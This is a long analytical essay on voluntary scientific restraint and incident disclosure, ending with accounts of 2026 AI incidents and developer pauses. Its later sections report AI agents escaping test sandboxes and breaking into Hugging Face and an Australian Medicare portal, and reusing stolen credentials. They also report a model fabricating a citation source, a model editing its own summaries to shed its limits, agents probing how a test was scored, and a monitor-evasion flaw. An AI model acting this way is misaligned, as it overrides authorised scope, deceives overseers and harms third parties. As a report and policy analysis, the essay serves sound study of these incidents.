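*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* describes decades of largely voluntary screening with no binding enforcement, even after someone bought a fragment of smallpox DNA in 2006 without adequate checks. The Biden administration later made some federal funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screened, and President Trump issued an order that put more emphasis on enforcement. In an open letter reported by GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, signatories ask Congress to make screening and record-keeping compulsory. So even in the part of biology most like software, voluntary cooperation produced screening, but many of the people involved think it will take a law to get every supplier to screen.

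### Five proposed conditions

The lawyer Rahul Matthan proposed a different explanation in a 2026 column for Mint, an Indian business newspaper. He was asking why scientists had stopped working towards mirror life when calls to pause AI development had failed. He listed five conditions:

- Researchers in the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm.
- Investors had not put money into making mirror organisms.
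- Few enough people were involved for them to reach an agreement.
- No government had made it a national goal to build a mirror organism before its rivals.
- The field's leading researchers were willing to give up their own projects.

Matthan thinks that if any of the five conditions had been missing, some scientists might still be trying to make mirror life. The evidence is strongest for the last condition. Kate Adamala, the 2024 warning's lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on a major US government grant for research on mirror cells. She gave up a project she had funding for, which is more convincing than a promise from someone with no interest in the subject.

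The first is doubtful even for mirror life, because experts still disagree about the danger. It also was not necessary in 1974. The Berg letter stressed that the risk was only potential, and seven months later most participants at Asilomar thought they could contain it. Uncertainty may even have made the pause easier to accept, since researchers could expect to resume once they knew more.

Commercial interest did not prevent restraint in 1974, when Stanford applied for a patent during the moratorium. But the application was secret and companies had not yet begun competing for products, so the case is weak evidence about fields with large investments. Software is a stronger example of restraint despite financial incentives. Brokers have offered millions of dollars for a single exploit and governments compete to buy exploits, but many researchers report flaws to vendors instead. They can do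 this without giving up their careers, because vendors pay bounties and finders get public credit.

It is not enough for pioneers to stop once other people can do the work. Leading developers of CRISPR opposed using it to create gene-edited babies, but He Jiankui went ahead anyway. Similarly, Berg abandoned his own experiment in 1971, but others still planned to do it until scientists asked the whole field to hold off in the 1974 letter.

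Matthan's five conditions therefore probably make restraint easier, but they are not general requirements. The list also omits whether anyone can repair the problem, whether a breach would be visible, and how the restraint might end. Nobody can yet make a mirror organism, so it is too early to know whether the five conditions are enough to keep the norm in place.

### Responsible Care and the lack of sanctions

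The chemical industry provides evidence from many more participants. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main US trade association created Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. Every member had to adopt it, but one of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and by the time of the main study the association had never expelled anyone for failing to comply.

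King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared two predictions about self-regulation programmes. Supporters expected members to improve through peer pressure, new values and shared advice. Sceptics expected some firms to join for the good publicity and then do little, because outsiders would struggle to tell them from firms making a real effort.

The study used official records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. Firms with higher emissions than expected were more likely to be members of the programme, perhaps because they had more to gain from its advice or reputation.

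Members did not improve faster than other firms, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms, so they were cautious about claiming that membership made firms worse. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period. Anyone who looked only at members might have credited Responsible Care with progress that non-members were making at least as fast.

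King and Lenox suggest that the kind of harm matters. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, so they have a direct reason to obey a shared limit. Chemical firms were mainly protecting the industry's reputation, which they could also do by influencing public opinion without cutting pollution. Critics similarly called the bird flu pause a communication strategy. Scientists considering mirror life are more like the fishermen, because a dangerous mirror organism would threaten them too.

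The US nuclear power industry had a more successful self-regulation programme, by the account King and Lenox cite. It involved fewer companies, which competed less with one another, and a government regulator could act on what the industry's own inspectors found. The regulator once ordered a plant to shut down after the industry body shared its assessment. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who understand the work but do not belong to the group they judge. Software researchers act as informed outsiders when they set a vendor a deadline. Biologists in 2012 had no equivalent, because the people best able to judge the experiments often did similar work.

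Responsible Care later added outside inspection and a way to discipline members. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the changes seemed to have helped. Later comparisons are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds that compulsory outside certification, introduced in 2005, had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, finds no statistically significant effect on accidents either.

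Inspection may still have had an effect that was too small to detect. Another possible explanation for these results is that the original codes told firms what procedures to have but not how far to cut emissions. If inspectors checked only the procedures, a firm could pass without reducing its emissions. Compliance with the Berg letter or a disclosure deadline is easier to check because each specifies a particular experiment or date.

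### What so few cases can support

King and Lenox warn that they studied only one programme, despite the number of firms in it. The comparison of dual-use research also covers few cases, with far fewer participants. If each of the eight features the table lists before the outcome were simply present or absent, there would be 2⁸, or 256, possible combinations. Six cases can cover at most six of them, so many explanations will fit the cases equally well.

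The cases are also a biased sample. Historians and journalists write about moratoriums that became famous and experiments that caused a scandal. They rarely hear about a scientist who quietly destroyed a virus, or a group that discussed a pause and never agreed on one. Anyone comparing the cases also knows how each one ended, which can influence their judgement of how small a field was or how much researchers lost by waiting.

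The cases are also not independent, because some people, including Berg, Baltimore and Relman, took part in more than one. If they brought the same ideas each time, a shared success or failure may reflect those ideas rather than the conditions in each field.

A few cases can disprove a general rule more easily than they can establish one. The 1974 moratorium shows that restraint doesn't always need a formal sanction, and the births in Shenzhen show that condemnation by leading scientists isn't always sufficient. Neither case is evidence of how often a new moratorium would succeed. To estimate that, researchers would need to record the conditions before they knew the outcome. They could still do this for mirror life, for example by predicting now whether the norm would survive a large private investment in mirror cells.

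## Reporting flaws and incidents in AI systems

Coordinated disclosure ought to suit an AI model that a company runs on its own servers better than it suits a biological virus, because the company can change the model. OpenAI or Anthropic, for example, can replace a hosted model for every user at once. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot do this because it cannot recall the copies.

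Much of the code around a model is ordinary software. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) mentions flaws in TensorFlow and PyTorch, two libraries for building models, that received CVE identifiers in the usual way. Flaws in the model itself are harder to handle this way.

### How a model's flaw differs from a bug

A software vulnerability usually comes from a mistake in the code, and anyone with the affected version can check for it. A model's flaw, however, may be only a tendency to make certain errors. Cattell and colleagues point out that people expect a spam filter to misjudge some messages, so its maker learns little from a report of one missed message, and even thousands may require only a routine update. But a repeatable way of getting messages past the filter is worth reporting. A developer would also act on a single output if it were bad enough.

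A model's tendencies are hard to confirm, and fixes are even harder to verify. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. A researcher who tries 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the developer retrains the model, 300 safe answers in a row are weak evidence of a fix, because the unrepaired model would produce the same result about 74% of the time. It would take about 3,000 safe answers in a row to bring that figure down to 5%. The unrepaired model would give about 1,000 dangerous answers a day if it received a million such requests daily.

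Fixing a flaw in an AI model may mean retraining it, changing its design or no longer offering it for some purpose. Retraining is less reliable than correcting a faulty line of code, and later training may bring the flaw back. Users of a hosted model often cannot tell which version they are using, and once the developer has changed the model, outsiders can no longer reproduce the original problem.

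The CVE system for software vulnerabilities covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model that treats one ethnic group worse than others may have no such weakness, so Cattell and colleagues use the wider term "flaw" for any unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. This definition invites more disputes, because a critic can compile ordinary errors into an alarming report, and a developer can reject a sound report by claiming that the error rate is normal, which outsiders may be unable to check.

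AI researchers also have no common list of flaw types and no agreed severity scale like the one on which the React flaw scored 10. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT published a note about it, but the problem never received a CVE identifier. Software security had similar gaps at first. CVE identifiers began in 1999, and the systems for classifying weaknesses and scoring severity only became established in the mid-2000s.

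Some tricks for getting past a model's safeguards also work on other companies' models, so a person who finds one may need to tell several developers. The vendors in Dan Kaminsky's case met and agreed on a common fix. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

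### Proposals for reporting flaws and capabilities

Cattell and colleagues propose that developers write an extended "model card" stating what the model is for and where its limits lie. Someone who found behaviour outside that description would report it to the developer. An automated check would try to reproduce the problem, and an independent panel would settle disputes. If many people used the model for something its developer had not planned, that use would also come within the model's scope. Otherwise, a developer could escape many complaints by describing its model narrowly. The panel would decide whether the reported behaviour is a fault at all, which software vendors have to argue about less often, but it would need members whom both developers and critics trusted.

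In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and a large group of specialists in AI, security and law made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted outside researchers to file standardised reports and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about many kinds of flaw and offer legal protection to the people who filed them. A shared system would pass each report to everyone affected.

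FLARE-AI is an attempt to build that shared system. Its designers compared 12 existing channels for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025. The reporting forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only three of the channels accepted anonymous reports, including Anthropic's but not Google's or OpenAI's. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know which channels existed.

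A person using FLARE-AI first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Anyone who answers yes to the last question gets advice on contacting the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. Everyone else fills in between six and 30 fields. They can then download the report, or send it in one step to any of dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and public databases. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, where an attacker might steal them.

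There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers tried early versions on flaws they had already found, and the designers used their complaints to improve the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether FLARE-AI increases reporting or helps recipients deal with reports faster. Making a report easier to send also does not give a developer a reason to act on it, whereas the threat of publication gave software vendors one.

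Coordinated disclosure could also cover dangerous capabilities. For example, a developer might discover during training that a new model could break into the computers that run power stations. The developer could tell a government coordinator, who would warn the agencies and companies able to secure those computers before another model gained the same ability. Outside testers and employees could report to the same office, but they would need legal protection because some have signed confidentiality agreements, and testing whether a model can work out nuclear secrets might break the law. The coordinator would also need to set deadlines for reports. A 2023 US executive order required some developers to give the government test results of this kind, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

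A power company warned of a flaw in its software could patch it, but a health ministry would have no comparable fix if it learned that an AI model could help design a new virus.

### Safe harbour for AI researchers

Researchers usually need an account to test a hosted AI model, and the developer can close that account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research on most kinds of sensitive flaw. Some researchers had already lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

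Longpre and colleagues asked developers for a legal safe harbour for researchers who followed the developer's disclosure policy, and a technical safe harbour that would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. To provide the second, a developer could let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualified, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

The US Department of Justice's 2022 policy against charging good-faith researchers concerns security flaws, so someone who provokes a model into giving racist or dangerous answers cannot be sure it applies. Longpre and colleagues wanted protection for research into any behaviour that a developer's usage policy normally forbids.

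They reported that fear of losing access led people to choose less sensitive subjects, delay publication or share findings only with close contacts. They based this on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues, which are good evidence that researchers were worried but cannot show how much research was lost. Developers have a reason to keep some control, because closing accounts is one way they stop misuse and a criminal could claim to be doing research. Letting universities vet people would reduce that danger, but it might exclude independent researchers.

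By 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had channels for reporting vulnerabilities, but these did not cover every flaw. Google, for example, directed reports of some harmful content to a separate channel. The designers of FLARE-AI still described safe harbour for good-faith researchers as essential. They acknowledged that a reporting system would not settle questions about researchers' legal liability.

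### When developers' own agents broke into other systems

In the most serious cases of 2026, it was the developer who needed to send a warning. AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into other organisations' computers while developers were testing them or using them internally.

In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

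A monitoring alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. OpenAI says that when the two companies compared findings, Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

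The other case began earlier but came to light later. In June OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

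| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |

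OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly once it had made the connection, but it had failed to act on earlier signs. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. An alert in June did not stop the tests either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI has conceded that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

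In the Australian case, OpenAI also took too long to report what it knew. Its security team found the break-in while reviewing old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack and had recorded it by 12 August, but the company didn't tell anyone in Australia for another 29 days. It later said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

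The Australian government then lost more time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from documents released to parliament. OpenAI sent its e-mail to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked the inbox once a day and read the e-mail about a day and a half after it was sent. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the vulnerability on 19 September, nine days after the e-mail arrived.

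OpenAI reported the flaw through a normal route for vulnerabilities, but its agent had already exploited it. OpenAI also investigated further before telling Services Australia, so the portal stayed online for 34 days after the company recorded the incident. Anyone else who found the flaw in those weeks could have used it. A short warning in August would have let Services Australia close the portal while OpenAI worked out the details.

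Both sides also had reasons to keep the matter private for a while. On 18 September Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing unless both sides consented. That could have given the agency time to finish its checks, but the portal was already offline, so by then delaying publication did little to protect it from attackers. Five days later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in and called OpenAI's handling of the notice "unacceptable", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

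Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported unintended behaviour by their models months after it happened.

### What victims and outside reviewers added

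Three days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, other AI executives were demanding more detail. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) added that agents involved in the attack had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners.

Hugging Face published its own analysis at about the same time. Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had already said that its agents meant no harm. Hugging Face's agreement made OpenAI's account more credible because Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion and less reason to excuse it.

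On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. The same day METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI safety, published 91 pages on the agents' behaviour, which they had examined at OpenAI's request. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an improvised board. OpenAI had said in July that the agents were looking for solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how it was scored.

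OpenAI limited this review to events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), so the outside reviewers could not check how its staff had responded to the warnings in May and June. The account of those months comes from OpenAI's own report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises as a series of missed signals. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing such an unflattering account, but it still chose what the outside reviewers could examine.

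### OpenAI's reporting framework

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, six days after the e-mail to Australia. "Misalignment" here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI had sometimes waited until it could report several cases together.

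Any employee can now flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times:

| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Complex, or may require notice to a third party | No fixed time |

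OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, a model could not find a source for an answer, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited that. In another, a model altered the summaries it used to continue its work, in order to disregard its normal limits. OpenAI warned that the six cases did not show how often such behaviour occurred. Researchers can learn from individual reports, but to tell whether the problem was growing, they would need a consistent count of cases and the number of runs OpenAI had checked.

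The fixed times do not cover the most serious cases. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The six reports left out the Medicare break-in, although OpenAI had known about it for more than a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this was because the break-in belonged on the same track, where OpenAI aims to publish a first notice "as soon as possible". Complex investigations take time, but OpenAI could still set a deadline for telling the victim, separate from the one for publishing a full account.

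Hugging Face had the same kind of leverage over OpenAI as Google's Project Zero has over vendors, since it had noticed the intruder and could publish its evidence. Services Australia did not know about the break-in until OpenAI wrote to it. When only the developer knows about a break-in, the victim and the public depend on the developer to report it against its own interest. An employee could disclose it, but might lose their job for doing so.

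OpenAI said that there was no industry-wide standard for these disclosures and that it hoped its framework would be a first step towards one. It also said it was working on ways to report incidents to the US government. By then it had paused some training in response to the summer's incidents.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. The Next Web points out that these rules may not apply to the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never released it. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI sold a version of that model to the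 public, so the company might have had to report that model's role in the attack.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the law defines involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

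Neither of the OpenAI break-ins clearly meets California's definition. If the Medicare case had met it, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company wrote to Services Australia. But the law would have required OpenAI to tell only California officials, and not the Australian agency whose portal was still open to attack.

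## Voluntary pauses and restricted releases in AI

California's reporting law and OpenAI's framework apply once an AI system has done something alarming. Developers can also act earlier, by limiting who may use a model or by pausing work on the next one. OpenAI and Anthropic both did this in 2026, and each decided for itself when to stop and when to resume.

### Holding a model back

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest of four versions in February 2019. It released the next two in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far.

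The two Brown University students had released their copy of the full-sized model in August. They estimated the computing cost at about $50,000 and said they had no previous experience with language models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to copy GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI's staff and others. His restraint made little difference once the Brown students released their copy, as the unilateralist's curse would predict. Their release showed that OpenAI could delay access by some months but could not control it. The delay may not have prevented much harm, since OpenAI found little sign of misuse even after the copy was available.

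Students can't cheaply copy today's leading models, so Anthropic had more control in April 2026, when it offered Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations instead of the public. It wanted defenders to use the model to find vulnerabilities before attackers had anything similar. The release resembled coordinated disclosure, except that the early warning covered a whole class of flaws the model could find.

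Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter critical of the company. Many of the repairs needed more time than the head start allowed. In November, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects still had no known patch, though that excludes any fixes the 50 organisations made in their own products.

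OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely in September 2026 but restricted what most people could do with it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. In one test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. OpenAI gave the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, and planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme.

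Everyone else got a version that should refuse such work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests designed to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Separate monitoring software might catch the attempt, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. But this kind of restriction is still easier to get around than Anthropic's, because anyone with an account can keep trying.

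### Two open letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The letter called for a pause that included all the main developers and that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the developers did not agree quickly.

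No leading developer announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he was describing existing plans, and he thought the letter lacked technical detail. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

Several signatories of the 1974 Berg letter gave up experiments they could have done themselves, whereas most signatories of the 2023 letter had no large training run to stop. The 2023 limit was also harder to apply. A biologist could tell in advance whether an experiment joined viral DNA to a plasmid, but nobody could be sure before training whether a model would be more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI would also have lost the most from the pause, because its rivals could have complied with the letter while they caught up with GPT-4.

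*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, asks for government-backed tools to slow development. This demand is less urgent than an immediate halt, but it addresses a weakness of the 2023 letter, which gave developers willing to stop no way to make their rivals stop too.

### Anthropic's promise and its revision

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and described the safeguards a model would need on reaching each one. It promised to pause training if capabilities advanced faster than the safeguards, until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic set these conditions for pausing and resuming before it knew which model they would affect, when it had little to lose by being strict.

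In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards.

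That argument is strongest if the main danger is that a careless company will build a powerful model first. It is weaker if the danger is that nobody yet knows how to control such a model, because a careful company in a hurry might fail too. It also assumes that rivals would not slow down in response. The exception would apply most of the time, since Amodei himself says leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

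The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, questions whether Anthropic needs to be in front. Anthropic hopes its example will lead competitors to adopt responsible practices, but thezvi argues that it could set that example from second place, and that by racing it encourages others to race. The newsletter Tech Trenches is harsher about Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did the same. In its view, Anthropic will never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival will always refuse.

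The revision makes other companies' promises less convincing too. OpenAI says it will slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk, but it decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's 2023 policy was more specific, and the company still changed it when competition made it harder to keep.

### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI's first pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July 2026 the company shut down a service used in training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks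 and gets rewards for good results. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller runs and tests.

During the pause, OpenAI isolated the computers that run code written by its models and extended its monitoring of what the models do. The new system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. In the most serious cases, staff should stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. This substantial, continuing use of computing power is better evidence of a change in practice than the two-week pause alone.

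On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web got around the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company permanently stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models.

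OpenAI announced the wider pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

To test its defences, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, using previously unknown software flaws and services that staff had misconfigured. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the company's count of 11 days, which starts with the incident on 20 September. Training resumed six days after the public announcement.

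OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier AI training about three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published a separate pilot review of the company's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not checked the repairs. The reviewers therefore confirmed that OpenAI had security problems, but not that it had fixed them before training resumed.

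In late September OpenAI also scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within its authorised scope, so a newer version can evidently do worse on a quality the company cares about. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

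### Anthropic's partial pause and its six-week delay

Anthropic also interrupted some work in the summer, after its models broke into three organisations during tests. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes halting external cyber evaluations and pausing the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, adds that the company temporarily suspended some tests in which models had internet access.

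On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to make the model harder to steal and more likely to behave as intended. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees would follow.

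Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, so the delay could hurt Anthropic if a rival is close behind. But Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law thus gives outsiders some assurance that a delay took place, but it doesn't help them judge whether January is late enough.

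| Pause in 2026 | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Who decided it could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins during tests | Some cyber tests and riskier training | Several weeks | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reached the internet | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | 11 days by OpenAI's count | OpenAI |
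| GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on staying within scope | Its public release | Permanent, though a successor followed on 17 November | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, November | A higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks; still in force in early December | Anthropic |

### Should companies slow down together?

Amodei opposes a complete stop, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. He thinks AI will bring great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. But he wants companies to slow down enough to make the work safe, and thinks only a law would get all of them to comply. Among other measures, he proposes compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Regulators could also block the training or release of a model that reached certain capabilities without matching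 improvements in safety.

Altman has taken a similar position. SmarterX's *OpenAI pauses frontier AI training* reports that, after the first pause, he wrote that he expected "confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress". Hours after Amodei's November essay, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Such limits have the same difficulty as the 2023 letter, because they would require a measure of a model's intelligence that competitors accepted.

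In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. One company's delay is evidence that firms can restrain themselves when they see a problem, but Amodei's concern is about a company that sees the problem and continues anyway.

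President Trump rejects a slowdown because of China. He said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and that people who wanted a slowdown were trying to stop the country's progress while it was well ahead. The same week, he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. Anthropic says the lead Trump wants to protect is also what makes a delay feasible, since a company or country that is well ahead can wait without losing its place. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months at most, which would be long enough for a six-week delay but not for many of them.

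On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It runs to one page, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the four things each company agreed to do:

- monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not break into other systems;
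- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess them;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

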